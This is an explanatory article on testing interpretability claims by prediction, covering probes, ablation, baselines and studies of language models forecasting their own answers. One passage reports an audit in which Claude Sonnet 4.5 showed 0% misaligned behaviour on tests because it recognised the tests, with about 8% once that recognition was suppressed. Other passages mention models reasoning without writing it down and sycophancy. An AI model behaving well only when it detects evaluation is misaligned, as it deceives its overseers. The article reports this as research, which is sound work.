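# Testing Interpretability by Prediction: Self-Prediction and Forecasts from Model Internals

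## What it means to test an explanation by prediction

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design how a network learns but not what it learns. Explanations of its behaviour therefore come afterwards. They can come from researchers who study the network's internal numbers, from programs that do this automatically, or from language models asked to explain their own answers. Any of these explanations can sound right and still be wrong. One way to test an explanation is to use it to predict what the model will do on an input nobody has tried, then run the model and compare.

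### From text to activations to output

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recomputes the list at every position in the text, partly by attention, which mixes in numbers from other positions, and partly by a small network that works on each position alone. The numbers at these intermediate stages are the model's activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, which determine the arithmetic, are fixed after training. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

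Anyone who holds the weights can record all of this, but reading it is harder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions read plausibly, but the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful, meaning that they reflect what drives the model's output. The team therefore checked its case studies with independent methods.

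An interpretability claim links something about a model, usually something inside it, to what the model does. For example, a researcher might claim that a particular neuron, which is a single number in a layer's list, makes the model choose masculine word forms when the sentence is about a doctor. Black-box research uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box research also uses its activations and weights.

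A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. To build one for verb tense, they run the model on a few thousand sentences, store the activations from one layer, label each sentence as past or present, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from those activations. If the formula also works on sentences that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains information about tense.

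Ablation goes further by changing the model. Researchers remove or neutralise a component, for example by setting a neuron to zero or to its average value, and run the model again to see how the output changes. A related technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". If researchers overwrite its activations at one layer with those from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the completion changes to "Paris", the activations they replaced helped produce the city's name.

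### Three things to predict

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's own output, the label or token it produces. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the scientific sense, an expectation that follows from a theory and counts against the theory if it fails. Tests of explanations use the scientific sense. The target model is the model whose behaviour is being forecast, and the predictor is the person, program or model that makes the forecast.

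Some forecasts predict what an intervention will do. A researcher who thinks a neuron represents the gender of a noun can predict that ablating it will make the model's word endings less reliable without affecting its arithmetic. "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), gives a more general example. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers can assign a meaning to, and steering means adding or subtracting that pattern while the model runs.

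Other forecasts concern the target's output on a new input, such as whether it will answer a question correctly or refuse a request, with nothing inside the model altered. The predictor may use activations, a written explanation, or only the target's past answers.

In self-prediction, the target model predicts a property of its own output on a given input, such as whether its answer would begin with a vowel, without producing that output first.

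Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A probe may forecast a model's answers well from information that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that models encoded linguistic properties their training task did not require, and Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Ablating the information the probe relies on may therefore leave the answers unchanged. Researchers disagree over how much this matters if the forecasts remain accurate.

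Conversely, an ablation that reliably changes the output shows that a component matters on the tested inputs, but not what it computes or which other inputs will activate it. A forecast for a new input needs both. The size of the effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that after attention heads are ablated, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A component that normally contributes a lot to the output can therefore look unimportant. Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit, so the immediate disruption is poor evidence of what the region does.

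*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at what looked like valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. If two proposed mechanisms give the same answer on every possible input, correct output forecasts cannot favour either. Only forecasts about interventions can, because the mechanisms differ in which parts of the model should matter and how.

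Self-prediction is less closely tied to explanation. A model might forecast its own answers because it has some access to the process that produces them, or because training has taught it how similar models tend to answer, which an outsider could also learn. Either way, the person who asked gets a forecast but no description of the mechanism. Researchers could also map a mechanism in full detail inside a model that cannot report anything about it. Next-token training does not require the parts of a network that describe its behaviour to draw on the parts that produce that behaviour.

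### What a fair test needs

The predictor has to commit to a forecast before seeing the outcome, because almost any explanation can be adjusted afterward to fit what happened. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two probabilities to distinguish fitting old observations from predicting new ones. Let $E$ be the explanation, $x_T$ the observations its makers fitted it to, and $x_I$ observations they could not have seen at the time. They call $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability of the old observations if the explanation is true, its accuracy, and $P(x_I \mid E)$ its fruitfulness. A list of everything the model has done so far would have perfect accuracy but no fruitfulness, since it implies nothing about the next input. The forecast should also rule out some possible outcomes. "The model will sometimes fail on hard questions" is almost certain to come true, so it is nearly worthless as a test. Ayonrinde and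 Jaburi call the degree to which an explanation concentrates probability on a small part of what could happen its precision.

The new inputs used to test an explanation can be held-out or out-of-distribution. A held-out input was not used to form the explanation or train the predictor, though it may closely resemble inputs that were. An out-of-distribution input, such as a question in another language or a much longer problem, differs systematically from the data used to train the model or form the explanation. Testing on held-out inputs exposes an explanation that merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a coincidence present throughout the data.

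Lee and colleagues give an example of such a coincidence. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it picks the masculine *el doctor*. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data were a man and every man a doctor, "the neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" would fit sentences like these equally well. Holding out a tenth or half of the sentences wouldn't help, because both readings lead to the same forecast for each one. The difference matters because only the first reading amounts to a bias in the model. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor can separate the two, since the neuron should be active if it responds to doctors and inactive if it responds to men. For a man who is a nurse, the forecasts are reversed. Researchers have to look for inputs like these, because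 only inputs from outside the original pattern can settle which reading is right.

The result must then be compared with a baseline, which is the accuracy a predictor reaches without the explanation or internal information under test. Predictive gain is the accuracy with that information minus the baseline. The comparison is fair when the baseline predictor lacks only that information. For a probe on activations, the baseline predictor is a classifier that learns from the same examples but sees only the text of the question. For a person reading an explanation, it is another person who sees the same examples without the explanation. For a model forecasting itself, it is a second model trained on the same record of the first model's answers, a set-up known as cross-prediction. If the baseline predictor also has less data or computation, the gain may come from that difference instead.

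The choice matters a lot when a model's answers are skewed. Suppose a model has to say whether sums are even or odd, and it says "even" 80% of the time, rightly or wrongly. A predictor correctly forecasts the model's answer on 82% of new sums.

| Comparison predictor | Its accuracy | Apparent gain of the 82% predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 32 points |
| Guesses "even" at random 80% of the time | 68% | 14 points |
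| Always guesses "even" | 80% | 2 points |

Only the last row is a serious comparison, since a person who knows only the model's habit could score that well. The extra two points in a score of 82% can come from very few correct forecasts of "odd". Suppose a predictor forecasts "odd" for 60 of 1,000 sums and is right 40 times. It then gets 780 of the 800 "even" answers and 40 of the 200 "odd" ones, for a total of 820. It has missed four in five of the answers that depart from the habit, which are the ones an explanation ought to help with. On 100 sums, the same rates would mean four correct forecasts of "odd" and two wrong ones, which could easily happen by chance. And if a classifier that sees only the text of the sums also reaches 82%, the activations have added nothing to the accuracy of a probe with that score.

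### Who asks for prediction, and why

Lee and colleagues argue that two models can score the same on a benchmark even if one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a shortcut that fails once conditions change. An explanation that supports forecasts could show where the second model will fail before it does. They therefore want interpretability claims to be falsifiable (some test could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold across repeated analyses and on shifted data) and predictive.

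They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards or gets more than a "maybe" for prediction. The families are sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary; concept bottleneck models, which pass a decision through concepts that experts have labelled; attention patterns; and probes. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measurements, but the paper cites specific failures to support them. In one, a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat data, failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

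Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had earlier tied understanding a network to being able to predict its behaviour, and they treat validating explanations, including by prediction, as an unsolved problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid explanation must make testable predictions, but they also value explanations that are simple and hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily patch them to fit contrary data. Using criteria besides prediction seems right, since a large enough black-box predictor might forecast a model well without explaining it.

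Two of the largest industrial teams have meanwhile changed course. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's group announced that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that researchers in the field easily fool themselves and should tie their work to tasks with an objective measure of success. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, on which the team spent much of 2024. For a long time the team judged progress by how closely and how sparsely the autoencoders reproduced the model's activations, but it could not say what a given score meant. It learned more from a failed prediction. It had expected a probe built on the autoencoders' features to work better on out-of-distribution data, because the features were easier to interpret, but it mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues now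 advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complexity only where those fall short.

An interpretability method can give a useful result on a task without forecasting what a model will do. Nanda and colleagues cite an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers subtracted the activation pattern associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention exposed behaviour that the tests had missed, but it did not show how often the unaltered model would misbehave in real use.

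Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Its long-term programme had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The uses Lindsey gives for interpretability include explaining misaligned behaviour after it happens, catching it while it happens, and anticipating how future training will shape a model's alignment.

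## Models trained to predict their own answers

To test self-prediction, researchers ask a model what it would do with some input, then run it on that input in a separate conversation. Laine and colleagues (2024) included such questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model can report about itself and its circumstances. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well on them, according to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). But a model may score well only because it has learned how similar models tend to answer, so a good score doesn't show where its forecasts come from.

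Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, addressed this with cross-prediction. They trained a second model on the first model's answers and tested whether it could predict the first model as well as the first model predicted itself. In many later studies of self-prediction, researchers copy this design or criticize it. The main figures are the same in the October 2024 preprint and the version published at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025).

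*Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection* defines introspection by ruling out other sources of knowledge. A model M1 has introspective access to a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not meet this definition because any competent model can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't either, because the developer is likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be introspective, unless the training data contained enough negative feedback on M1's multiplication for M2 to draw the same conclusion.

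### The hypothetical question

In one example, the team asks a model for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it received that question. The correct forecast is "o". They collect the ordinary answers at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, so there is one definite answer to forecast.

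The questions are about a property of the answer because a model could get "What would your output be?" right without forecasting anything. It could ignore the words about a hypothetical situation and answer the embedded question as usual. The properties include the answer's first, second or third character or word, whether the answer starts with a vowel, and whether a numerical answer is even or odd. For multiple-choice questions, the model has to say whether its choice would be in a given set, such as B or D. For questions about values, it has to say whether its choice would match a description. In one example, the possible replies to a proposed large price increase are to go ahead or to object that it is unfair to customers, and the model has to forecast whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking reply.

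The first word is a weaker test than the others. When the task is to name the next country or animal, the answer is usually one word, so asking for the first word is nearly the same as asking the question the team wanted to avoid.

The model also has to answer without writing any reasoning first. Otherwise it could write "Lion" and then report the second letter, "i", which takes almost no self-knowledge beyond the ability to answer the original question. Without written reasoning, it has to work out both the animal and the second letter of its name before it produces a token.

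Without extra training, the models predicted properties of their own answers poorly, so the team fine-tuned them, which means training the finished models further. Each model was trained on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, each paired with the correct property of the model's own answer. The questions came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about wealth and power. The test questions came from six other datasets, including story sentences, sequences of animals, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completion was tested on predicting the second character of an animal's name. Because the properties were the same in training and testing, the test shows transfer to new tasks but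 not to new properties.

The baseline predictor always gives the most common answer. The team computed it separately for each model, task and property, and counted a self-prediction score as a failure if it didn't beat the baseline.

Training raised average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. These averages combine questions with two possible answers and questions with dozens, so they have no single chance level. GPT-4o's accuracy varied from property to property.

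| Property GPT-4o had to forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice is in a given set of options | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| Choice matches a described value | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Answer starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% |
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% |
| Number is even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% |

The 40.4% score for even or odd is below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as a wrong forecast. The models often said that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. Part of the improvement from training therefore comes from willingness to answer in the right format. The 49.8% score for the second character is better evidence of a new ability, since it is high for a question with so many possible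 answers. On the third word, even the trained GPT-4o did no better than the baseline.

### The outside predictor

Higher accuracy after training could still come from learning the statistics of the 30,000 examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the target's answers. They first fine-tuned the target on its own answers. This slightly changed how the target answered ordinary questions, so they recorded its answers again and trained the second model on the new record. Both models saw the same number and mix of examples. The second model had a small advantage because it learned from the same version of the target that it would have to predict.

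| Target model | Forecasts itself | Outside predictor | Outsider's accuracy | Advantage of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 70B | 36.6% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | GPT-4o | 34.9% | 13.7 points |

Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was more capable overall. If one model had predicted both better, the simplest explanation would have been that it was the better predictor. GPT-3.5 was an exception. Its advantage over other models in predicting its own answers was only 0.8 points on the held-out tasks, and it had no advantage on new questions from the training tasks.

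More training examples did not bring GPT-4o's predictions of Llama 70B up to the 48.5% accuracy that Llama achieved in predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 34.7% with 5,000, then levelled off at about 35% (35.2% with 10,000, 34.5% with 20,000 and 35.1% with 30,000).

This leaves two published figures for the same pair of models: 31.8% from the main comparison and 35.2% from the highest point in the separate experiment on the amount of data. Even at 30,000 examples, the size used in the main comparison, the separate experiment gave 35.1%. Neither version of the paper explains this difference of about three points. With the 35.2% figure, Llama's advantage shrinks from 16.7 points to 13.3, which is still large.

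The team considered several other explanations. The outsider's training questions addressed it as "you" although the answers belonged to another model, which might have confused it. When the team changed the wording to "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy at forecasting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%. The target might also have already had knowledge about itself, perhaps memorised, that the outsider lacked. The team argues against this by pointing out that targets forecast themselves badly before training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that refuses half the questions will score badly whatever it has memorised.

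The experiment also doesn't fully meet the team's own definition of introspection. Under that definition, the outsider has all of M1's training data, but the outsider in the experiment got only examples of M1's behaviour. The team assumes that these are roughly equivalent for this purpose. They also acknowledge that one outsider's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that nobody could derive it from the data.

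Later comparisons of this kind have given mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested a related task, in which fine-tuned models describe internal features and other parts of a target model's processing. It reports that targets explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a stronger Qwen model could outperform Llama on questions about Llama's own behaviour, so general capability mattered at least as much there as being the model in question. Barez and colleagues conclude from the research so far that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Even a consistent advantage might reflect similarity rather than privileged access, since no other model is as similar to the target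 as the target itself.

### Forecasting the odds

At temperature 1, a model doesn't always give the same answer, because the software draws each token according to its probability. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second character of that answer, a perfect forecaster would say "a" with probability $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$ and "e" with probability $0.3$. Binder and colleagues call a model calibrated if its forecasts match the actual probabilities in this way.

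They took 1,000 held-out prompts, sampled 20 ordinary answers and 20 forecasts for each, and sorted the possible properties into $B$ bins according to how often they actually occurred. In each bin they compared the average actual probability $\bar{p}_b$ with the average probability $\bar{q}_b$ in the model's forecasts. The mean absolute deviation is the average gap:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{q}_b\right|$$

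A score of zero would be perfect. A predictor that always gave the overall frequency of each letter would do badly, because its forecast would be the same whether a letter was nearly certain or nearly impossible on a given prompt.

For the second character of Llama 70B's animals, the deviation was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. The outside predictor's deviation was still 21.3 points. The drop to 8.7 is surprising because the training examples were collected at temperature 0, so they recorded only the most likely answer, not its probability or the runners-up. A model that had learned only the recorded answers would be expected to give "a" 100% of the time, not 70%.

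GPT-4o's forecasts of itself deviated less than the outsider's on all four properties the team checked, most clearly on questions about values (6.9 against 42.4). Llama's results were less consistent. On the value questions, its deviation was 25.3, worse than the outsider's 19.5 and about the same as before training.

### When the behaviour changes

Another experiment tested whether a trained model has simply stored facts about how it used to answer. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to forecast itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. This changed GPT-4o's answers, including those to prompts outside the 1,000 examples. Suppose it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". When it is asked for the second character of its answer, forecasts based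 on stored facts about its old behaviour would still give "o", while forecasts that depend on whatever now produces its answers would give "h".

On held-out prompts where the answer had changed, the forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. On two-way questions, a forecast that misses the new answer must match the old one, so random guessing would match the new answer 50% of the time. GPT-4o's forecasts matched the new behaviour on 76.0% of the value questions and 66.4% of the questions about sets of options. GPT-4's results were similar overall. Llama 70B's were weaker, and its forecasts matched its old behaviour on 69.6% of the questions about sets of options.

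This is good evidence that at least the two GPT-4 models weren't relying on a fixed store of old answers. It is less direct evidence of privileged access. The team argues that an outsider trained on the same Claude answers would be unlikely to change in the same way and so could not forecast the new behaviour, but they didn't test this. Models began to lose their ability to predict themselves when trained on more than 1,000 of the new examples, though early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would reduce this decline.

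Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar effect with more realistic behaviour. They gave the model Qwen3-8B prompts that contained a cue, such as a hint naming one answer to an exam question, and trained it to predict how its answer would change without the cue. The training labels all described the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed. Although they penalised changes to the model's ordinary answers during training, those answers still shifted somewhat, so on some test questions the old and current behaviour implied different forecasts. In those cases, the model's forecasts matched its current behaviour, rather than the old behaviour it was trained to predict, 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories on Reddit, and 63% for refusals.

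The effect disappeared without the penalty. The model's behaviour then moved much further from the labels, and its forecasts matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. Guo and colleagues think that the labels must mostly agree with the model's behaviour throughout training for its forecasts to become linked to that behaviour. When they regenerated the labels at every step and made a fixed share of them wrong, the link appeared once about 70% were right, but not at 60%. They also replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the examples. The trained Qwen still forecast its own behaviour better than Llama's, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. One experiment with different learning rates went against their explanation, so agreement with the labels is probably not the only condition.

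### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. When a model is asked what the second character of its answer would be, its earlier layers would work out the answer much as they would for the ordinary prompt, and later layers would then extract the character. For "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers would arrive at "Fuji" and the later ones would turn that into "u", so the model would output only "u".

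If this is right, it would explain several of the results. A model would forecast itself better than an outsider could because the outsider's layers would arrive at their own answer, which is often different. Forecasts would change along with behaviour because both would depend on the same processing. They would also be calibrated, even after training on single answers, if the layers carry forward several candidate answers with their probabilities and not just the most likely one. But the team inferred this from behaviour and did not look inside a model to check.

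Guo and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of exam questions with the same hint but different answers, patching one layer and token position at a time. For each patch, they measured how far it moved the model's answer and how far it moved its forecast about the hint. The two effects were strongly correlated ($r = 0.89$), so activations that mattered for the answer tended to matter for the forecast too. Some correlation would arise without any self-simulation, because the model has to read the same question in either case. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty, whose forecasts did not follow its current behaviour. The higher correlation is consistent with forecasting reusing the processing that produces the answer, but it doesn't show that an answer appears in one layer and its property in a later one.

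Self-simulation would also limit what we can infer about the model from a correct forecast. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, because the forecast would depend on internal states that an outsider lacks. They argue that introspection in a stronger sense requires internal states that represent other internal states. They compare self-simulation to sentiment analysis, where a model uses its hidden states to label a review as positive, but nobody concludes that it is examining them. Similarly, a model could run its usual processing and report one letter of the result without representing anything about how it got there.

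### Where self-prediction fails

The failures give some support to the idea that models predict their answers by simulating them. A network produces only one token per pass through its layers, so it normally has to write the first word of an answer before it can get to the second. If a model simulates its answer within a single pass, its accuracy should drop quickly after the first word. GPT-4o predicted the first word of its answer correctly 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. For Llama 70B, the figures were 67.3%, 12.2% and 6.1%. The drop isn't conclusive, because an answer can branch in more directions as it gets longer, which may make later words harder for anyone to predict.

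Most models also failed to beat the baseline when predicting properties of longer texts. The team asked them to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an answer, and whether a film review would be positive or negative. Binder and colleagues point out that a model probably cannot simulate a whole review in one pass. The film review shows most clearly that the difficulty lies in the length of the text to be simulated rather than the complexity of the forecast, because the forecast is a single word with only a few options.

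Self-prediction failed in a different way on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. After a model had answered a question, the team asked whether it would change its answer if the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 70B, trained to forecast this about itself, was right 74.5% of the time, far above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. The small difference could well be chance, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Perhaps Llama couldn't simulate an exchange that continues past its next reply, and both models learned from the examples which sorts of question make Llama back down. That explanation would fit the idea that models predict themselves by self-simulation, but the team didn't test it, and Guo and colleagues later found that a model's forecasts about a related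 kind of sycophancy did follow changes in its own behaviour.

Without the outside predictor, Llama's 74.5% against a baseline of 50% would have looked like one of the clearest successes in the study.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to forecast one of the first ten words of their answer without written reasoning, and accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the prompts or the scoring must have been easier. An untrained GPT-4o scored 55.8%, far more than the trained GPT-4o managed on second and third words in the earlier test. Across four tasks, models forecast themselves better on average than other models forecast them ($p = 0.021$), but the other models hadn't been trained on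 the target's answers, so they lacked the information that made the earlier comparison fair.

Naphade and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict something closer to a long output. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded which it chose after writing out its reasoning. Then they asked it to forecast that choice without writing out any reasoning first. The forecasts matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. The model may be able to anticipate where its reasoning will lead, or the request for a forecast may just make it treat the dilemma more carefully. The team's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to the second explanation. The request spread that model's attention over more of the text, which the team thinks leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

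### Why not just run the model?

Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can give it the prompt, and they conclude that their tasks have no practical use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make the same concession about training a model to forecast how editing its prompt would change its behaviour, since one could make the edit and see what changes.

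Researchers hope that models can learn from questions with checkable answers and then report accurately where no simple check exists, such as on their goals or on assumptions that might cause trouble in an unfamiliar situation. This requires the skill to carry over to new kinds of question, and in these experiments it mostly didn't. Binder and colleagues tested the trained GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on Predict Tokens, a task that closely resembles the training. A control model trained on similar tasks, but not to predict itself, stayed at 0.26. Over the whole dataset, the self-predicting model scored 0.48 and the control 0.49. Self-prediction training also didn't clearly improve the model's ability to detect whether a suggestion had biased its answers, or to coordinate with copies of itself.

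More varied training data may help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of prompt edits, each aimed at an unexpected behaviour found mainly in real user conversations. The models then became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from an exam question's prompt would change their answer, a task they had not been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models do this by introspection.

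## Whether self-prediction shows special access or only similarity

Binder and colleagues found that models have an advantage in forecasting themselves, but this may come from similarity rather than privileged access. Llama 70B and GPT-4o come from different companies and were trained on different data. If each model forecasts by working out how it would answer, it will do best on the target whose answers are most like its own, which is itself.

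An experiment can separate special access from similarity if it tests how well models predict others that closely resemble them. Suppose a model forecasts an unrelated model correctly 30% of the time, a relative from the same family 40%, and a near-copy of itself 49%. Similarity would explain nearly all of its advantage in predicting itself if it were right 50% of the time, but would not be enough if it were right 65% of the time. The closest relatives in Binder and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which differ far more than near-copies would.

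### Near-copies as outsiders

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this kind of comparison with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. None was trained in self-prediction. In the first experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways.

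The direct preference comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences as text:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If the first sentence is a hundred times more probable than the second, this is about 4.6. To measure the prompted preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, the team asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel any tendency to answer "1".

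If a model's prompted preferences draw on its own direct preferences, they should correlate more strongly with those than with the direct preferences of any other model, however similar. The team ranked pairs of models by similarity. The most similar were OLMo models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, followed by the base and chat versions of one model, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. They also measured similarity by the correlation between two models' direct preferences.

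Song and colleagues analysed 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right don't help distinguish between models. A model's prompted preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of a near-copy or another relative. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and then by just 0.03. After controlling for the second measure of similarity, the match between a model's own prompted and direct preferences was slightly worse than expected. They conclude that there is no "same model effect" beyond similarity.

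That analysis can miss accurate self-reports, though. Suppose a model's prompted preferences were perfect copies of its direct ones. They would then correlate with another model's direct preferences as strongly as the two models' direct preferences correlate with each other. On a graph of fit against similarity, every pair would lie on a straight line, with the model paired with itself at the end, where both values are 1. The analysis would therefore find no same-model effect. Noise in the reports would make the line shallower but would not create an effect. The missing effect is therefore weaker evidence against introspection here than the low correlations between a model's prompted preferences and its own direct ones, which never exceeded 0.25.

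The wording of the questions may explain some of this. When asked which sentence is better English, a model can answer from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. Models with 70 billion weights or more chose the grammatical sentence more often when prompted than when their preferences were measured directly.

The second experiment is less open to this objection. The models chose between two words to continue a text, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Nonsense has no correct continuation, so models can't agree on it merely because they are both right. Again, the more similar two models were, the better one's prompted choices matched the other's direct preferences. A model's prompted choices matched its own preferences no better than this similarity would predict. The team acknowledges that larger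 closed models might do better. Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues also tested models without self-prediction training, but they asked about the models' own outputs. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
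|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word of the answer it would write | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Forecast the choice it would make after written reasoning | 54–70% |
| Paraphrase recognition | Pick the wording of a question that led to its answer | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

Heads-Up is so easy that it doesn't separate the models. The paraphrase recognition scores are hard to interpret because the main text describes five candidate questions but the prompt in the appendix lists three. If there were three, guessing would score 33%, close to the lowest scores.

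The team measured each model's self-advantage against the average score of all the other models. This average combines related and unrelated models, and the team didn't control for similarity. A further analysis adjusts for each model's general skill and each target's difficulty, but not for effects specific to a pair of models, such as how similar they are. The ten models include three from OpenAI and three Gemini models from Google, so the team could have checked whether related models forecast each other better than unrelated ones do, but they don't report doing so.

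The dilemma task has its own comparison. The team generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the two options, averaged over ten runs with written reasoning, $p'$ its forecast of that choice and $p^*$ its immediate answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$:

$$KL(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

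The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning ($p$), forecasts 70% ($p'$), and gives A 50% when it answers immediately ($p^*$). Then $KL(p \parallel p')$ is about 0.03 and $KL(p \parallel p^*)$ is about 0.19, so the forecast is much closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate answer is.

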